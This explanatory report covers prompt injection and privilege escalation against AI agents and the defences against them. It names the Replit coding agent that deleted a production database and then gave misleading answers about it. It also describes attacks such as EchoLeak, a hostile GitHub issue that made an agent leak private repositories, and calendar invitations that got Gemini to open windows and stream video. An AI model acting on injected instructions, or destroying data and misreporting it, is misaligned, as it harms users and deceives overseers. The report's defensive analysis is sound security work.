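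Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate in that it affected a real product, but it had no known victims.

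Microsoft has since faced other Copilot flaws that let outsiders obtain information by injecting commands. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes one from March 2026, with a severity of 7.1, and lists it as not exploited. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records another from June.

### A bug report that exposed private projects

EchoLeak depended on several gaps in Microsoft's protections. Another attack from 2025 worked even though the software connecting the agent to its data had no bug.

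GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can file a bug report, called an issue, on a public repository. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration by two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs. They set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones, and used GitHub's MCP server to connect it to an agent in Claude Desktop running on Claude 4 Opus.

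The researchers then filed an issue on the public repository with instructions for any agent reading it. When the account's owner asked the agent to look at the open issues, it collected information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one. Anyone could read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because the server works on the user's account. This is ambient authority. The agent needed access to public bug reports for its task, but its credential covered the private repositories too.

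The owner was authorized to make every call the agent made, so Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server. The company recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, and it offers software to enforce such rules. This limit would have stopped the leak, but it would also block ordinary work that involves two repositories, such as updating a public project to match a private library.

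Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can avoid the attack by carefully checking what the agent does, but the researchers suspect that many users choose to always allow the agent's actions.

Willison (2025), writing about EchoLeak, gives three conditions for this kind of data theft: the system can access private data, it reads an attacker's text, and it can send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The third condition can be easy to overlook because a system can send data out by loading an image or proposing a code change, neither of which looks like sending a message to an outsider.

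### Have real attackers done this?

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that the company Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the browser. The assistant waited for the user to click before running any of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that a person had made the click. Any other browser extension could forge that click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had let the assistant act without asking, this happened silently. The forged click is a confused deputy attack that requires no hidden instructions.

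*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. This is evidence that they are preparing attacks, but it does not establish that anyone has lost data.

In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency was investigating a reported breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes the case as a potential milestone for autonomous cyberattacks, so the attacker apparently used their own agent rather than borrowing the rights of one that the victim had deployed. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face also affected a real company, but no outsider was directing those agents.

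None of these reports confirms that a real attacker has stolen data by exploiting the rights of someone else's agent. Such a theft could be hard to recognise afterwards, because an access log might record only that an employee's assistant opened files the employee was allowed to open.

### Deletion, overload and failures that spread

Disrupting a service can be easier than stealing data from it, because deleting a file doesn't require a way to send data out. In tests by He and colleagues, the attack deleted an application's database on all six coding harnesses, which were shipped products.

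Agents have also deleted live data without an attacker's involvement. Sotiropoulos describes a Replit coding agent that invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. OWASP cites a December 2025 news report that Google's coding platform had deleted an entire drive.

These accidents show that people have given agents enough access to cause this kind of damage, although they were not privilege escalation. An attacker who could steer the same agent would have the same access. How long the damage lasted would depend on the backups and on whether the agent's credential allowed it to delete those too.

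An attacker can make a service unavailable by exhausting its resources, without deleting anything. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker gets an agent to call a resource-intensive tool repeatedly until the system runs out of computing power or reaches a usage limit. OWASP proposes this as a possible attack and does not report testing it.

Resource exhaustion becomes privilege escalation when the attacker uses up an allowance they were not given. Suppose a company lets each customer run 20 searches a day, while its agent's own account can run 10,000. A customer who gets the agent to run all 10,000 prevents anyone else from using the agent's search until the next day. Counting the agent's searches against the allowance of the customer who requested them would prevent this. A limit on the agent's account alone would control the company's costs but still let one customer shut out all the others.

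Failures can also spread between agents that trust each other's output. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents accept its alert, isolate networks and shut down services, so the company causes its own outage. If an outsider had planted the alert, they would have caused a shutdown that only the security team had the right to order.

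OWASP describes another scenario, in which corrupted data from a customer-service agent causes errors in the agents that handle loans and detect fraud. Those agents treat the errors as temporary and keep retrying until they overwhelm the company's core systems. Retries multiply along a chain. If three agents in a row each try a failing call four times, one request to the first agent can produce

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

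calls to the service at the end.

These OWASP examples are hypothetical, although some are written in the past tense. The laboratory experiment by Bappy and colleagues provides evidence that false information can spread through a chain of ten agents, but it does not show that an attacker could take down a company's services.

### Calendar invitations that operated a home

An attack can have physical effects if one of the agents controls physical devices. Ji and colleagues showed this with a smart lock on a test system. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed it by attacking assistants that the public was already using, namely Google's Gemini on the web and on phones and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant.

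The attacker needed only the victim's email address. In the home-device attacks, the researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim later asked Gemini about upcoming events, an orchestrator passed the request to a calendar agent, which returned the events, including the title with the instructions.

To limit how agents could influence one another, Google let only the orchestrator start other agents and kept each agent's working text private. But the orchestrator still had to read the calendar agent's answer, which included the hostile title. The title instructed the orchestrator to wait for the user's next ordinary reply. When the user thanked Gemini, the orchestrator called the home-control agent to open the windows. Other invitations made Gemini turn on a boiler or the lights.

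The sender of the invitation had permission to propose a meeting but ended up using the owner's control over the home. The calendar agent had no access to the windows itself, so the attack needed the handover, as in the ServiceNow case.

On Android phones, the assistant could also open other apps, which have permissions of their own. One invitation made it open Zoom and stream video of the user to the attacker. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) holds that privilege escalation occurs in this attack when the invitation gets the model to take on a new role. Under the authority test, the escalation comes later, when the assistant starts the video call. Until then, the attacker has influenced the model but has not used any of the victim's rights.

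Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of each of 14 threats and estimated how much a set of proposed defences would reduce those risks.

| Result of the attack | Risk without the defences | Estimated risk with the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the windows | Critical | Medium |
| Streams video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| Sends information from the user's emails to the attacker | Critical | Medium |
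| Switches on the boiler | High | Low |
| Turns the lights on or off | High | Low |
| Deletes a calendar event | Medium | Very low |

The researchers adapted their rating method from a car security standard. An attack's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy ratings. They rated opening the windows as critical because someone could photograph the user at home, and rated the danger of a burglary one step lower.

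The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. For the window attack, these are 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for the knowledge required, 3 for preparation time and 2 for what the user has to do:

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

An attack with an average score of 2.4 or more counts as very likely. With the proposed defences, the researchers lower the scores to 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, which average 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for an unlikely attack. One more point on any score would have kept the window attack at high risk instead of medium.

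These ratings are judgements about how easy the attacks are. The paper reports no success rates, and the researchers tested only their own accounts. It also reports that 73% of the threats are rated high to critical, although its own list gives ten out of 14, or 71%. Some attacks would fail against users who have stopped their calendars from automatically adding invitations from strangers, but that setting would not help against a colleague or a former partner whom the calendar already recognises.

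The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google responded by requiring confirmation for more sensitive actions, including control of devices. It also improved its handling of suspicious links and its detection of hostile instructions. Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its products.

Google then reran the original attacks and many variations and reported that the new defences worked. Nassi and colleagues did not publish their own retest. User confirmation should work better here than it would have in the ServiceNow case, because a user who has just asked about meetings has good reason to be surprised by a request to open the windows.

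### From an office agent to a power plant

Operational technology is the equipment and software that runs physical processes, such as the pumps in a waterworks or the switches in a power grid. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives official guidance on using AI in these systems. CISA, the US agency responsible for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, published it on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries.

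CISA warns that a model of an industrial process may become less accurate over time and that AI may lead to safety procedures being bypassed. Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the guidance as four principles: operators should understand the risks of AI, consider each proposed use and its data carefully, set up governance with continuous testing, and build in safety practices such as human oversight.

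According to ClearanceJobs, the guidance follows the Purdue model, which arranges an organisation's systems in layers. Sensors and valves are at the bottom, then the controllers that operate them, then the screens and software that staff use to supervise the plant. The office network is at the top, and an agent that reads email and support tickets normally works there.

Privilege escalation on the office network can affect the plant only if several conditions are met. The two networks must be connected, possibly through something they share, such as an engineer's laptop or a maintenance database. The agent must be able to use that connection to send commands or change data that the control system relies on, and its credential must allow changes as well as reading. The control system must then accept the change without a person or another system stopping it.

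An attacker can also reach physical systems through a person who acts on an agent's output. Suppose an office agent keeps a list of recommended pump settings, and a technician types them into the control system every month. An attacker who gets the agent to alter the list could change how the pumps run, even though the agent has no connection to them. A technician who knows the pumps would probably notice an absurd setting but could miss a slightly wrong one.

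Plants can have safeguards that do not depend on the agent behaving correctly. A one-way link carries plant data to the office but nothing back. A controller can reject settings outside fixed limits, and a separate safety system can stop a machine that gets too hot. A mechanical relief valve opens at a certain pressure regardless of software commands. Staff may also be able to take manual control.

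These measures work the same way whether a dangerous command comes from a hijacked agent or a tired operator. They are less effective against an attacker who only wants to interrupt service. Shutting down is often the safe response to a fault, so the attacker may be able to cause an outage by triggering the safety system.

In an OWASP scenario, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water-treatment plant, and the agent shuts off the city's water and starts an automatic decontamination process. OWASP assumes that the agent directly controls the pumps and chemical dosing and can override its own safety settings. A plant that kept its safety limits outside the agent's control would be much better protected. The attack also begins on a trusted laptop inside the plant's network, so the scenario omits how an attacker would reach that network from the office.

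None of the attacks described so far reached a plant or a power grid. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence of safety, because operators may not make every incident public. The Gemini study shows that hijacked agents can operate physical devices, but Gemini already had a tool for opening the windows. The study does not show how often an office agent has a comparable route into a control system.

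### How OWASP calculates a severity score

OWASP's AIVSS gives each risk a numerical score based on expert judgement. Its example of Agent Access Control Violation is an agent that keeps administrator credentials from a previous session and uses them when it shouldn't, similar to the leftover administrator role described earlier.

The calculation starts with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. OWASP gives this flaw a base score of 8.7. An attacker can exploit it over a network with an ordinary user account, without any action by another person. A successful attacker gains extensive control over the system that the agent administers, but OWASP assumes that the damage stays within that system.

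OWASP then scores ten characteristics of the agent, giving each 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if fully present.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | The agent uses the old credentials without approval |
| Tools | 1.0 | It has powerful administrative tools |
| Natural language | 1.0 | Plain-language requests determine its plans |
| Context | 1.0 | It uses information about the system to choose actions |
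| Unpredictability | 0.5 | Its choices vary, but only within administrative tasks |
| Opacity | 1.0 | Nobody can audit why it kept and used the credentials |
| Persistence | 1.0 | The credentials last from one session to the next |
| Changing identity | 1.0 | It takes on an administrator's identity |
| Interaction with other agents | 0.5 | It works with one or two other systems |
| Self-modification | 0.0 | It does not need to change itself |

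The factors add up to 8.0. OWASP uses this sum to decide how much of the gap between the base score and 10 to add:

increase = (10 − base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

increase = (10 − 8.7) × 0.8 × 0.97 = 1.0088

The threat multiplier is 0.97 when someone has published a working demonstration, 1 when attackers are using the flaw and 0.5 when it is only theoretical. The last step allows for defences:

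AIVSS score = (base score + increase) × mitigation factor

AIVSS score = (8.7 + 1.0088) × 1 = 9.7088

OWASP rounds this to 9.7, which is in the critical band of 9.0 to 10. The mitigation factor of 1 means there are no effective defences, which OWASP assumes unless someone can show otherwise. Strong defences have a factor of 0.67, which would reduce the score to 6.5, or medium. OWASP describes that value as provisional, but it affects this result far more than the ten factors, which can only move the score between 8.7 and 10.

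The score also barely reflects how good the evidence for an attack is. It would still be 9.7 if criminals were exploiting the flaw every day, and 9.2, also critical, if the attack were purely theoretical. A critical score is therefore not evidence that the attack has happened.

Another weakness is that every factor has the same weight, although OWASP says that tools, identity and persistence matter most for this risk. The whole problem in this example is credentials that outlast their session, yet changing persistence from 1 to 0 would lower the score only to 9.6. The same change to the natural language factor would have the same effect.

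OWASP acknowledges the more basic limitation that its scores are ordinal. They rank risks, but the difference between 5 and 6 may not represent the same amount of harm as the difference between 9 and 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average the scores of different findings, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical.

The same objection applies to OWASP's own formula, because it divides the factor sum by ten, which averages ten ordinal ratings. A partly autonomous agent falls between one that needs approval for everything and one that needs none, but there is no evidence that it falls exactly halfway.

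The value assigned to a partial rating can change the severity level. In another example, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals. The base score is 2.1 and the factor sum is 6.5, including one partial rating, so the AIVSS score is 7.1, which is high. If a partial rating counted as 0.3 instead of 0.5, the score would be 6.9, which is medium. The access control example would stay at 9.7 because its base score leaves the factors little room to change the result.

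## Narrowing permissions at each handover

One way to limit the harm a misled agent can do is to give each agent in a delegation chain fewer rights than the one before it. Attenuation is the rule that rights may shrink at a handover but never grow. If Rᵢ is the set of rights an agent holds after handover i, then

Rᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Rᵢ

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. An agent that passes on an exact copy of its own rights meets this condition, so attenuation alone does not achieve least privilege. Each handover must also remove whatever the next task doesn't need:

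Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∩ needs(next task)

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, requires "scope reduction" at every step. It explains this only as never giving the recipient more permissions than the giver holds.

### A help-desk request with three handovers

Suppose Tom files ticket 412 because he can't log in. Nadia, an administrator, gives the ticket to a coordinator agent. The coordinator assigns the password reset to an account agent, which then asks a notice agent to email Tom. If each handover removes the rights that the rest of the task doesn't need, the agents hold the following.

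| Right | Nadia | Coordinator | Account agent | Notice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket 412 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read other tickets | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reset Tom's password | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reset other passwords | Yes | No | No | No |
| Delete accounts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Email Tom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email anyone else | Yes | No | No | No |

The company could instead let all three agents share Nadia's token, which is simpler to build. Every column would then match hers.

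Suppose the notice agent reads a template for its email, and someone has hidden instructions in it to reset the finance director's password and send the new one to an outside address. If the agent has a general tool for calling the company's systems, both calls succeed with Nadia's token, because she is allowed to do both, but fail with the narrowed token. The narrowed token also doesn't let the agent read tickets or delete accounts.

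The misled agent can still email Tom. The attacker could have it send him a link to a fake login page, and the message would come from the real help desk.

The narrowed token protects the company only if the agent has no other credential. If the notice agent has a service account that can email anyone, an attacker can get the agent to use that account instead.

Attenuation helps less when the attacker misleads an agent near the start of the chain. In Costello's ServiceNow test, the first agent to read the hostile ticket was running with an administrator's full rights, so it could have passed on the right to read the restricted ticket without breaking the subset rule. The company therefore has to narrow the rights before any agent reads the ticket. This is possible in Tom's case because the help-desk software already records who filed ticket 412 and can limit the coordinator to his account.

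### Tokens and scopes

OAuth is the usual way to give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an online calendar to read their itinerary from an airline. The user approves this on the airline's side, and an authorization server issues the calendar an access token, which it presents whenever it asks for the itinerary.

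The token's scopes list the kinds of access it gives, such as reading bookings but not changing them. The token may also name an audience, the service that should accept it. An ordinary bearer token works for anyone who presents it.

This arrangement suits one program calling one service. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, points out that OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that delegation has a single step. But an agent may act hours after the user has left and call several services for one task. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend to let the agent reuse the user's token or give it a broad, permanent key.

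### Exchanging one token for another

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 extension to OAuth by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets a program trade one token for another. The program submits a subject token, which identifies the person it is making the request for, and can add an actor token, which identifies whoever will use the new token.

In the help-desk chain, the account agent would send the authorization server a subject token for Nadia and an actor token for the notice agent. It would ask for a token that works only at the mail service and only for writing to Tom. The server checks both tokens and decides what to issue. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.

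The standard permits narrowing but does not require it, so the company has to configure its server to refuse requests for wider access. A careless request can also produce more access than the agent needs, because every scope in it applies at every service it names. If an agent needs to read a calendar and write email, and asks for both in one request, it is asking for

2 scopes × 2 services = 4 rights

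It would also be able to write to the calendar and read the user's email. Two separate tokens would avoid this.

The new token can represent impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token identifies only Nadia, so the mail service can't distinguish the agent from her. A delegation token has a subject field for Nadia and an actor field for the notice agent. A request without an actor token can produce only an impersonation token.

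*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends delegation because it leaves a record of who acted for whom. It also lets a service treat agents differently from people, for example by allowing Nadia to delete accounts herself but not through an agent. A subject token can list the parties that may act for the user, so the server can reject an unknown agent. But if the service doesn't check the actor field, a misled agent with a broad delegation token can do as much damage as one that impersonates Nadia.

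### Why earlier agents in the chain do not count

A delegation token can record the whole chain by nesting each actor's entry inside the next one's. The notice agent's token would name Nadia as the subject and the notice agent as the current actor. The notice agent's entry would contain the account agent's entry, which would contain the coordinator's.

A service that follows the standard must decide on access using only the token's main fields and the current actor. It must ignore the earlier actors, which Jones and colleagues call "informational only".

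Suppose the coordinator comes from an outside vendor, and the company wants its payroll system to refuse any request that has passed through that coordinator. The token's history would list the coordinator, but the payroll system could not refuse the request on that basis. The company would have to act earlier, when the coordinator gets its own token and is the current actor. The authorization server can leave payroll access out of that token, and attenuation then keeps it out of every later token in the chain.

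The restriction makes sense because the history is weak evidence. The standard doesn't require each agent to sign its own step, and Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking the history. They propose six formats, which differ in how much of the history they disclose and in whether a service can verify it or an agent only declares it.

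Even a perfect history would list only the agents that handled the request. Whoever hid instructions in the email template never asked for a token, so their name would not appear in it.

### Tokens that an agent can narrow by itself

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at each handover. A macaroon, a type of token introduced in 2014, lets its holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. It is a form of capability, because holding it gives access.

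The issuer starts with a secret key, k, and computes a signature for the token's identifier. To restrict the token, a holder adds a condition, called a caveat, and uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

sᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(sᵢ, caveatᵢ₊₁)

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute with the right key but practically impossible to reverse. The holder passes on the identifier, all the caveats and only the latest signature. The recipient can add another caveat but can't remove an old one, because that would require an earlier signature. The service knows k, so it can recompute every signature and check that the request meets every caveat.

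The coordinator might add the restriction "Tom's account only" to its token before passing it to the account agent. The account agent might then add "email only" before passing the token to the notice agent. Both agents can add these restrictions without waiting for a server.

The drawback of macaroons is that a misled or badly designed agent can hand one over without adding a caveat. An authorization server, by contrast, can refuse to issue a broad token, but an agent with an ordinary bearer token can bypass the server by sharing the token it already has. To prevent that, the issuer can tie each token to a cryptographic key that only its holder has. The next agent can't use a copied token, so it has to get its own.

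The service also needs the secret key to check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can create new ones. This makes macaroons awkward to use between companies. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to make one.

### What *Delegation Without Trust* found

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume that an attacker fully controls the output of an agent's model. A system passes their test only if the agent still can't exceed the rights it was given. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles.

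They consider four threats:

- An attacker misleads an agent into misusing rights it legitimately holds.
- An attacker steals a token and uses it elsewhere.
- Hostile text gets an agent to obtain or use permissions outside its task.
- An attacker takes over a helper agent that has more rights than its task needs.

From these they derive eight requirements and compare them with nine existing standards and token designs.

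| Requirement | Can fully meet it, according to Dantuluri and Sundi |
|---|---|
| Authority traces back to a person at every handover | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Rights can only narrow | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A stolen token does not work elsewhere | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Credentials expire quickly | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | SPIFFE |
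| Cancelled rights stop working promptly | None |
| A complete log resists tampering | None |
| Software outside the model decides on access | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

SPIFFE gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. Mutual TLS and DPoP tie a token to its holder's key. OpenID Connect adds user login to OAuth.

No entry covers the whole list, but these designs solve different problems and companies usually combine them. The more important gap is that no standard specifies how to combine them so that every handover produces a narrow, short-lived token tied to its recipient and checked outside the model. The ratings are the researchers' reading of the specifications. They rate MCP differently in two tables, on key changes, cancellation and logging, so the individual entries are less certain than the general finding.

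Dantuluri and Sundi also examined three frameworks for building agents. They ran a LangGraph program with a scripted agent in place of a model and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three met any of the eight requirements. MCP, which they judged from its specification, met some of them in part. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and developers who want the missing checks have to add them.

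The researchers then built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools, issues narrowed tokens and checks every call. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised helper could reach all 8,100 possible actions with a shared token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens.

These figures mostly follow from the design. A shared token reaches everything because the researchers gave it access to everything, and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks they simulated. Any sound signature scheme should reject random forgeries. The tests are useful evidence that the code works as intended, but they used no live model, so they do not show whether agents could finish real work with such narrow rights. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle.

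### From a user's wishes to a token

South and colleagues propose a way for a user to specify what an agent may do. One token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets limits such as an expiry time.

They distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks and limiting the resources it can use. A task limit, such as "draft a financial report", is closer to what users mean but hard for software to enforce. A resource limit, such as read-only access to one folder, is easy to enforce and works even if an attacker has fooled the model. They therefore recommend building on resource limits.

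Most users won't write formal access rules, so South and colleagues suggest that a model translate plain-language instructions into rules. A user might write that the agent may use the folders for one project but not the financial ones. The model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, and the user checks the list before it takes effect. South and colleagues leave the accuracy of the translation to future work, but it could be a weak point, because a user may not notice that a folder is missing from the forbidden list.

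### What MCP now requires

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an MCP server to check that each token it receives was meant for it. If the server calls another service, it must get a separate token and must never pass on the one it received.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns against servers passing the tokens they receive through to another service. That service may apply the wrong limits because it can't tell who is really calling, and it may record the wrong party in its logs. Someone with a stolen token could also use the server as a relay to extract data.

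This rule keeps a token from working at services it wasn't meant for, but it does not narrow the next token's permissions. A mail server complies even if its separate token lets it read every mailbox. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also makes authorization optional.

Many MCP servers lack even basic protection. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, more than 40% of which offered their tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. For those servers, following the existing rules would help more than a new standard.

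### Standards for agent identity

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, is working on several proposals. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. The group that wrote it includes staff from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta. According to the draft's IETF page, a working group has adopted it, which means the working group will develop it further but has not approved it as a standard.

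In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes a common way to record who is acting for whom across several types of token. That draft and the one by Prasad and colleagues began as individual submissions, which anyone can make.

The IETF's OAuth group held several meetings in September 2026 on whether the standard's old assumptions still hold. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) cautions that discussion there does not mean acceptance. Flanagan (2026) also reports, in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, that agent identification came up again at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, which included a session on tracing delegation. In April, *AI Identity* had found no production-ready standard that would let every service in a long chain trace a request back to a person. The drafts are meant to fill that gap,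 but companies can't yet rely on them to work across vendors' products.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has released a summary of the responses, and its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page lists a draft project description among the upcoming steps.

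### When a valid token does the wrong thing

Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks confused deputy attacks, but it can block only misuse that exceeds the token's limits. If the notice agent tries to send Tom a link to a fake login page, the broker will allow it because the token is genuine, the right agent presented it, and the action is permitted.

Lena's false note about the supplier's bank account could cause a larger loss. Even if Omar's agent has a token that covers one payment of up to £5,000 and expires in a minute, the agent can still send £5,000 to Lena.

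A more detailed token could name the account that should receive the money. NIST's *Back to the Future* mentions an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows such specific permissions. But if the agent fills in the account number after reading Lena's note, the token will authorise a payment to Lena. The number has to come from a source she can't change, such as a supplier register that only the finance team can edit, and the system has to verify that it came from there.

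An agent may also find a broader credential than the one it received, in which case narrowing the received token does little good. NIST warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, where even an agent with strictly limited access may find and use them.

So good credentials can be very useful for limiting the damage, although they don't prevent the deception. A smart lock that required a token for the front door would have blocked the search agent's request, provided the smart-lock agent couldn't use its own rights instead. But in the test where an attacker swapped the daughter's ID for another, the homeowner's agent needed the right to give someone access, and a token with that right would have worked for either ID.

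### Needs that nobody knows in advance

A common objection to narrow tokens is that nobody can list what an agent will need before it starts. For example, an agent investigating an unpaid invoice may find that it also needs the contract.

MCP handles this by starting with a few low-risk scopes and asking for more when the agent first needs them. In a chain, the extra right has to come from an agent or person who holds it. If the account agent can't read contracts, it can't pass that right to a helper, so the request has to go back to the coordinator or to Nadia. This keeps the rule intact but adds a delay.

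In long sessions, MCP's procedure can let an agent accumulate permissions. The guidance is that an agent requesting a new scope should also request its earlier scopes again, so that it doesn't lose them. An agent that has done ten different jobs may end up with the rights for all ten, much like the leftover administrator role described earlier. Starting each job with a fresh token would prevent this. If a server doesn't specify which scopes it needs, the fallback is for the agent to request every scope the server lists. Unless the authorization server or the user cuts the request down, a careless server configuration then produces the broad token that the procedure should avoid.

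### Approval fatigue

If every extra right requires a person's approval, people stop reading the requests and click "allow" out of habit. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person approves one to make them stop. MCP's guidance warns of a different problem, that users may decline a request with too many scopes.

South and colleagues suggest using fixed rules for routine cases and having a person decide rare or sensitive ones. The help-desk software could automatically allow a reset for the person who filed the ticket and ask Nadia before resetting any other account. This works only if the rules sort the cases correctly, and an attacker will look for a harmful action that counts as routine.

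Another option is to approve a whole plan at once. NIST notes that AI companies are working on such "flight plans". Nadia would answer one question instead of five, but a mistake in her answer would affect all five actions. This approach suits work with predictable steps better than the invoice investigation, where the plan changes as the agent learns more.

### Cancelling rights that have already spread

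Suppose the company discovers an attack and cancels the coordinator's token. The account agent already has its own token from an exchange, and under RFC 8693, cancelling the coordinator's token does not automatically affect it.

Short lifetimes limit the problem, but less than they appear to. If every token lasts five minutes and each exchange starts a new five-minute period, the account agent can exchange its token just before it expires. The notice agent then gets another five minutes, so access can continue for ten minutes after the company cancelled the coordinator's token. With m handovers after the cancelled token, and a lifetime of L, the longest delay is

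m × L

The company can avoid this by also attenuating each token's lifetime, so that no token outlasts the one it came from. Access then ends within five minutes, however long the chain is. Even so, an agent that makes one call a second can make 300 calls in that time.

A central service such as Dantuluri and Sundi's broker can make cancellation faster by checking every call against a list of cancelled tokens. A cancelled token and any tokens derived from it can then stop working almost at once. However, every agent then depends on the central service, and if it fails, the company must either stop all its agents or let them run without the check.

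## Tracking where instructions and memories came from

When Omar's agent pays Lena, every credential is valid. The warning sign is that the account number came from someone who isn't authorized to make payments.

Information-flow control, a method from the 1970s, can track where instructions and memories came from. A system attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label along when the data is copied or combined, and checks it before any important action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods for agents, observes that an action can be unsafe because of what influenced it, even if its content looks harmless.

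### The least trusted source decides

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rule precisely. In its simplest form there are two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and an operation called a join (⊔), which gives the label of anything made from two sources:

T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

An action gets the join of the labels of everything that influenced it, so one untrusted source makes the action untrusted. The agent may take a consequential action, such as sending an email outside the company, only if the action's label is T.

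Labels can also contain names. One kind lists everyone who could have written part of the data, and a join combines the lists. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's test for escalation needs the same information. Another kind lists who may read the data, and a join keeps only the names on both lists. Suppose Nadia, Omar and Tom may read a budget, while Omar, Tom and Priya may read a contract. The permitted readers of a summary of both are

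{Nadia, Omar, Tom} ∩ {Omar, Tom, Priya} = {Omar, Tom}

Language models make this harder, because nobody can reliably tell which sentence of the input shaped the output. Costa and colleagues therefore give a model's output the join of the labels on its entire input. This is safe but restrictive, because after an agent has read one stranger's email, everything it does in that conversation counts as untrusted.

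### A text message that tries to remove an app

Ji and colleagues' defence, SEAgent, applies the principle to systems with several agents. In one of their examples, a phone has one agent that reads text messages and another that changes settings. The user asks to hear a new message, which a stranger has written to make the first agent ask the second to uninstall Slack.

SEAgent records each step as a link in a graph.

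| Step | Link in the graph |
|---|---|
| The user asks the message agent to read the text | User → message agent |
| The reading tool returns the stranger's words | Reading tool → message agent |
| The message agent passes on the request | Message agent → settings agent |
| The settings agent tries to remove Slack | Settings agent → uninstall tool |

The settings agent receives only another agent's request to remove an app. The graph shows a path from the stranger's text to the uninstall tool, so SEAgent blocks the call before it runs, without having to determine whether the wording looks hostile.

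The graph can contain users, agents, tools and databases. Every component except the users is labeled before the system starts, and these labels stay fixed.

| Label | Applies to | Values |
|---|---|---|
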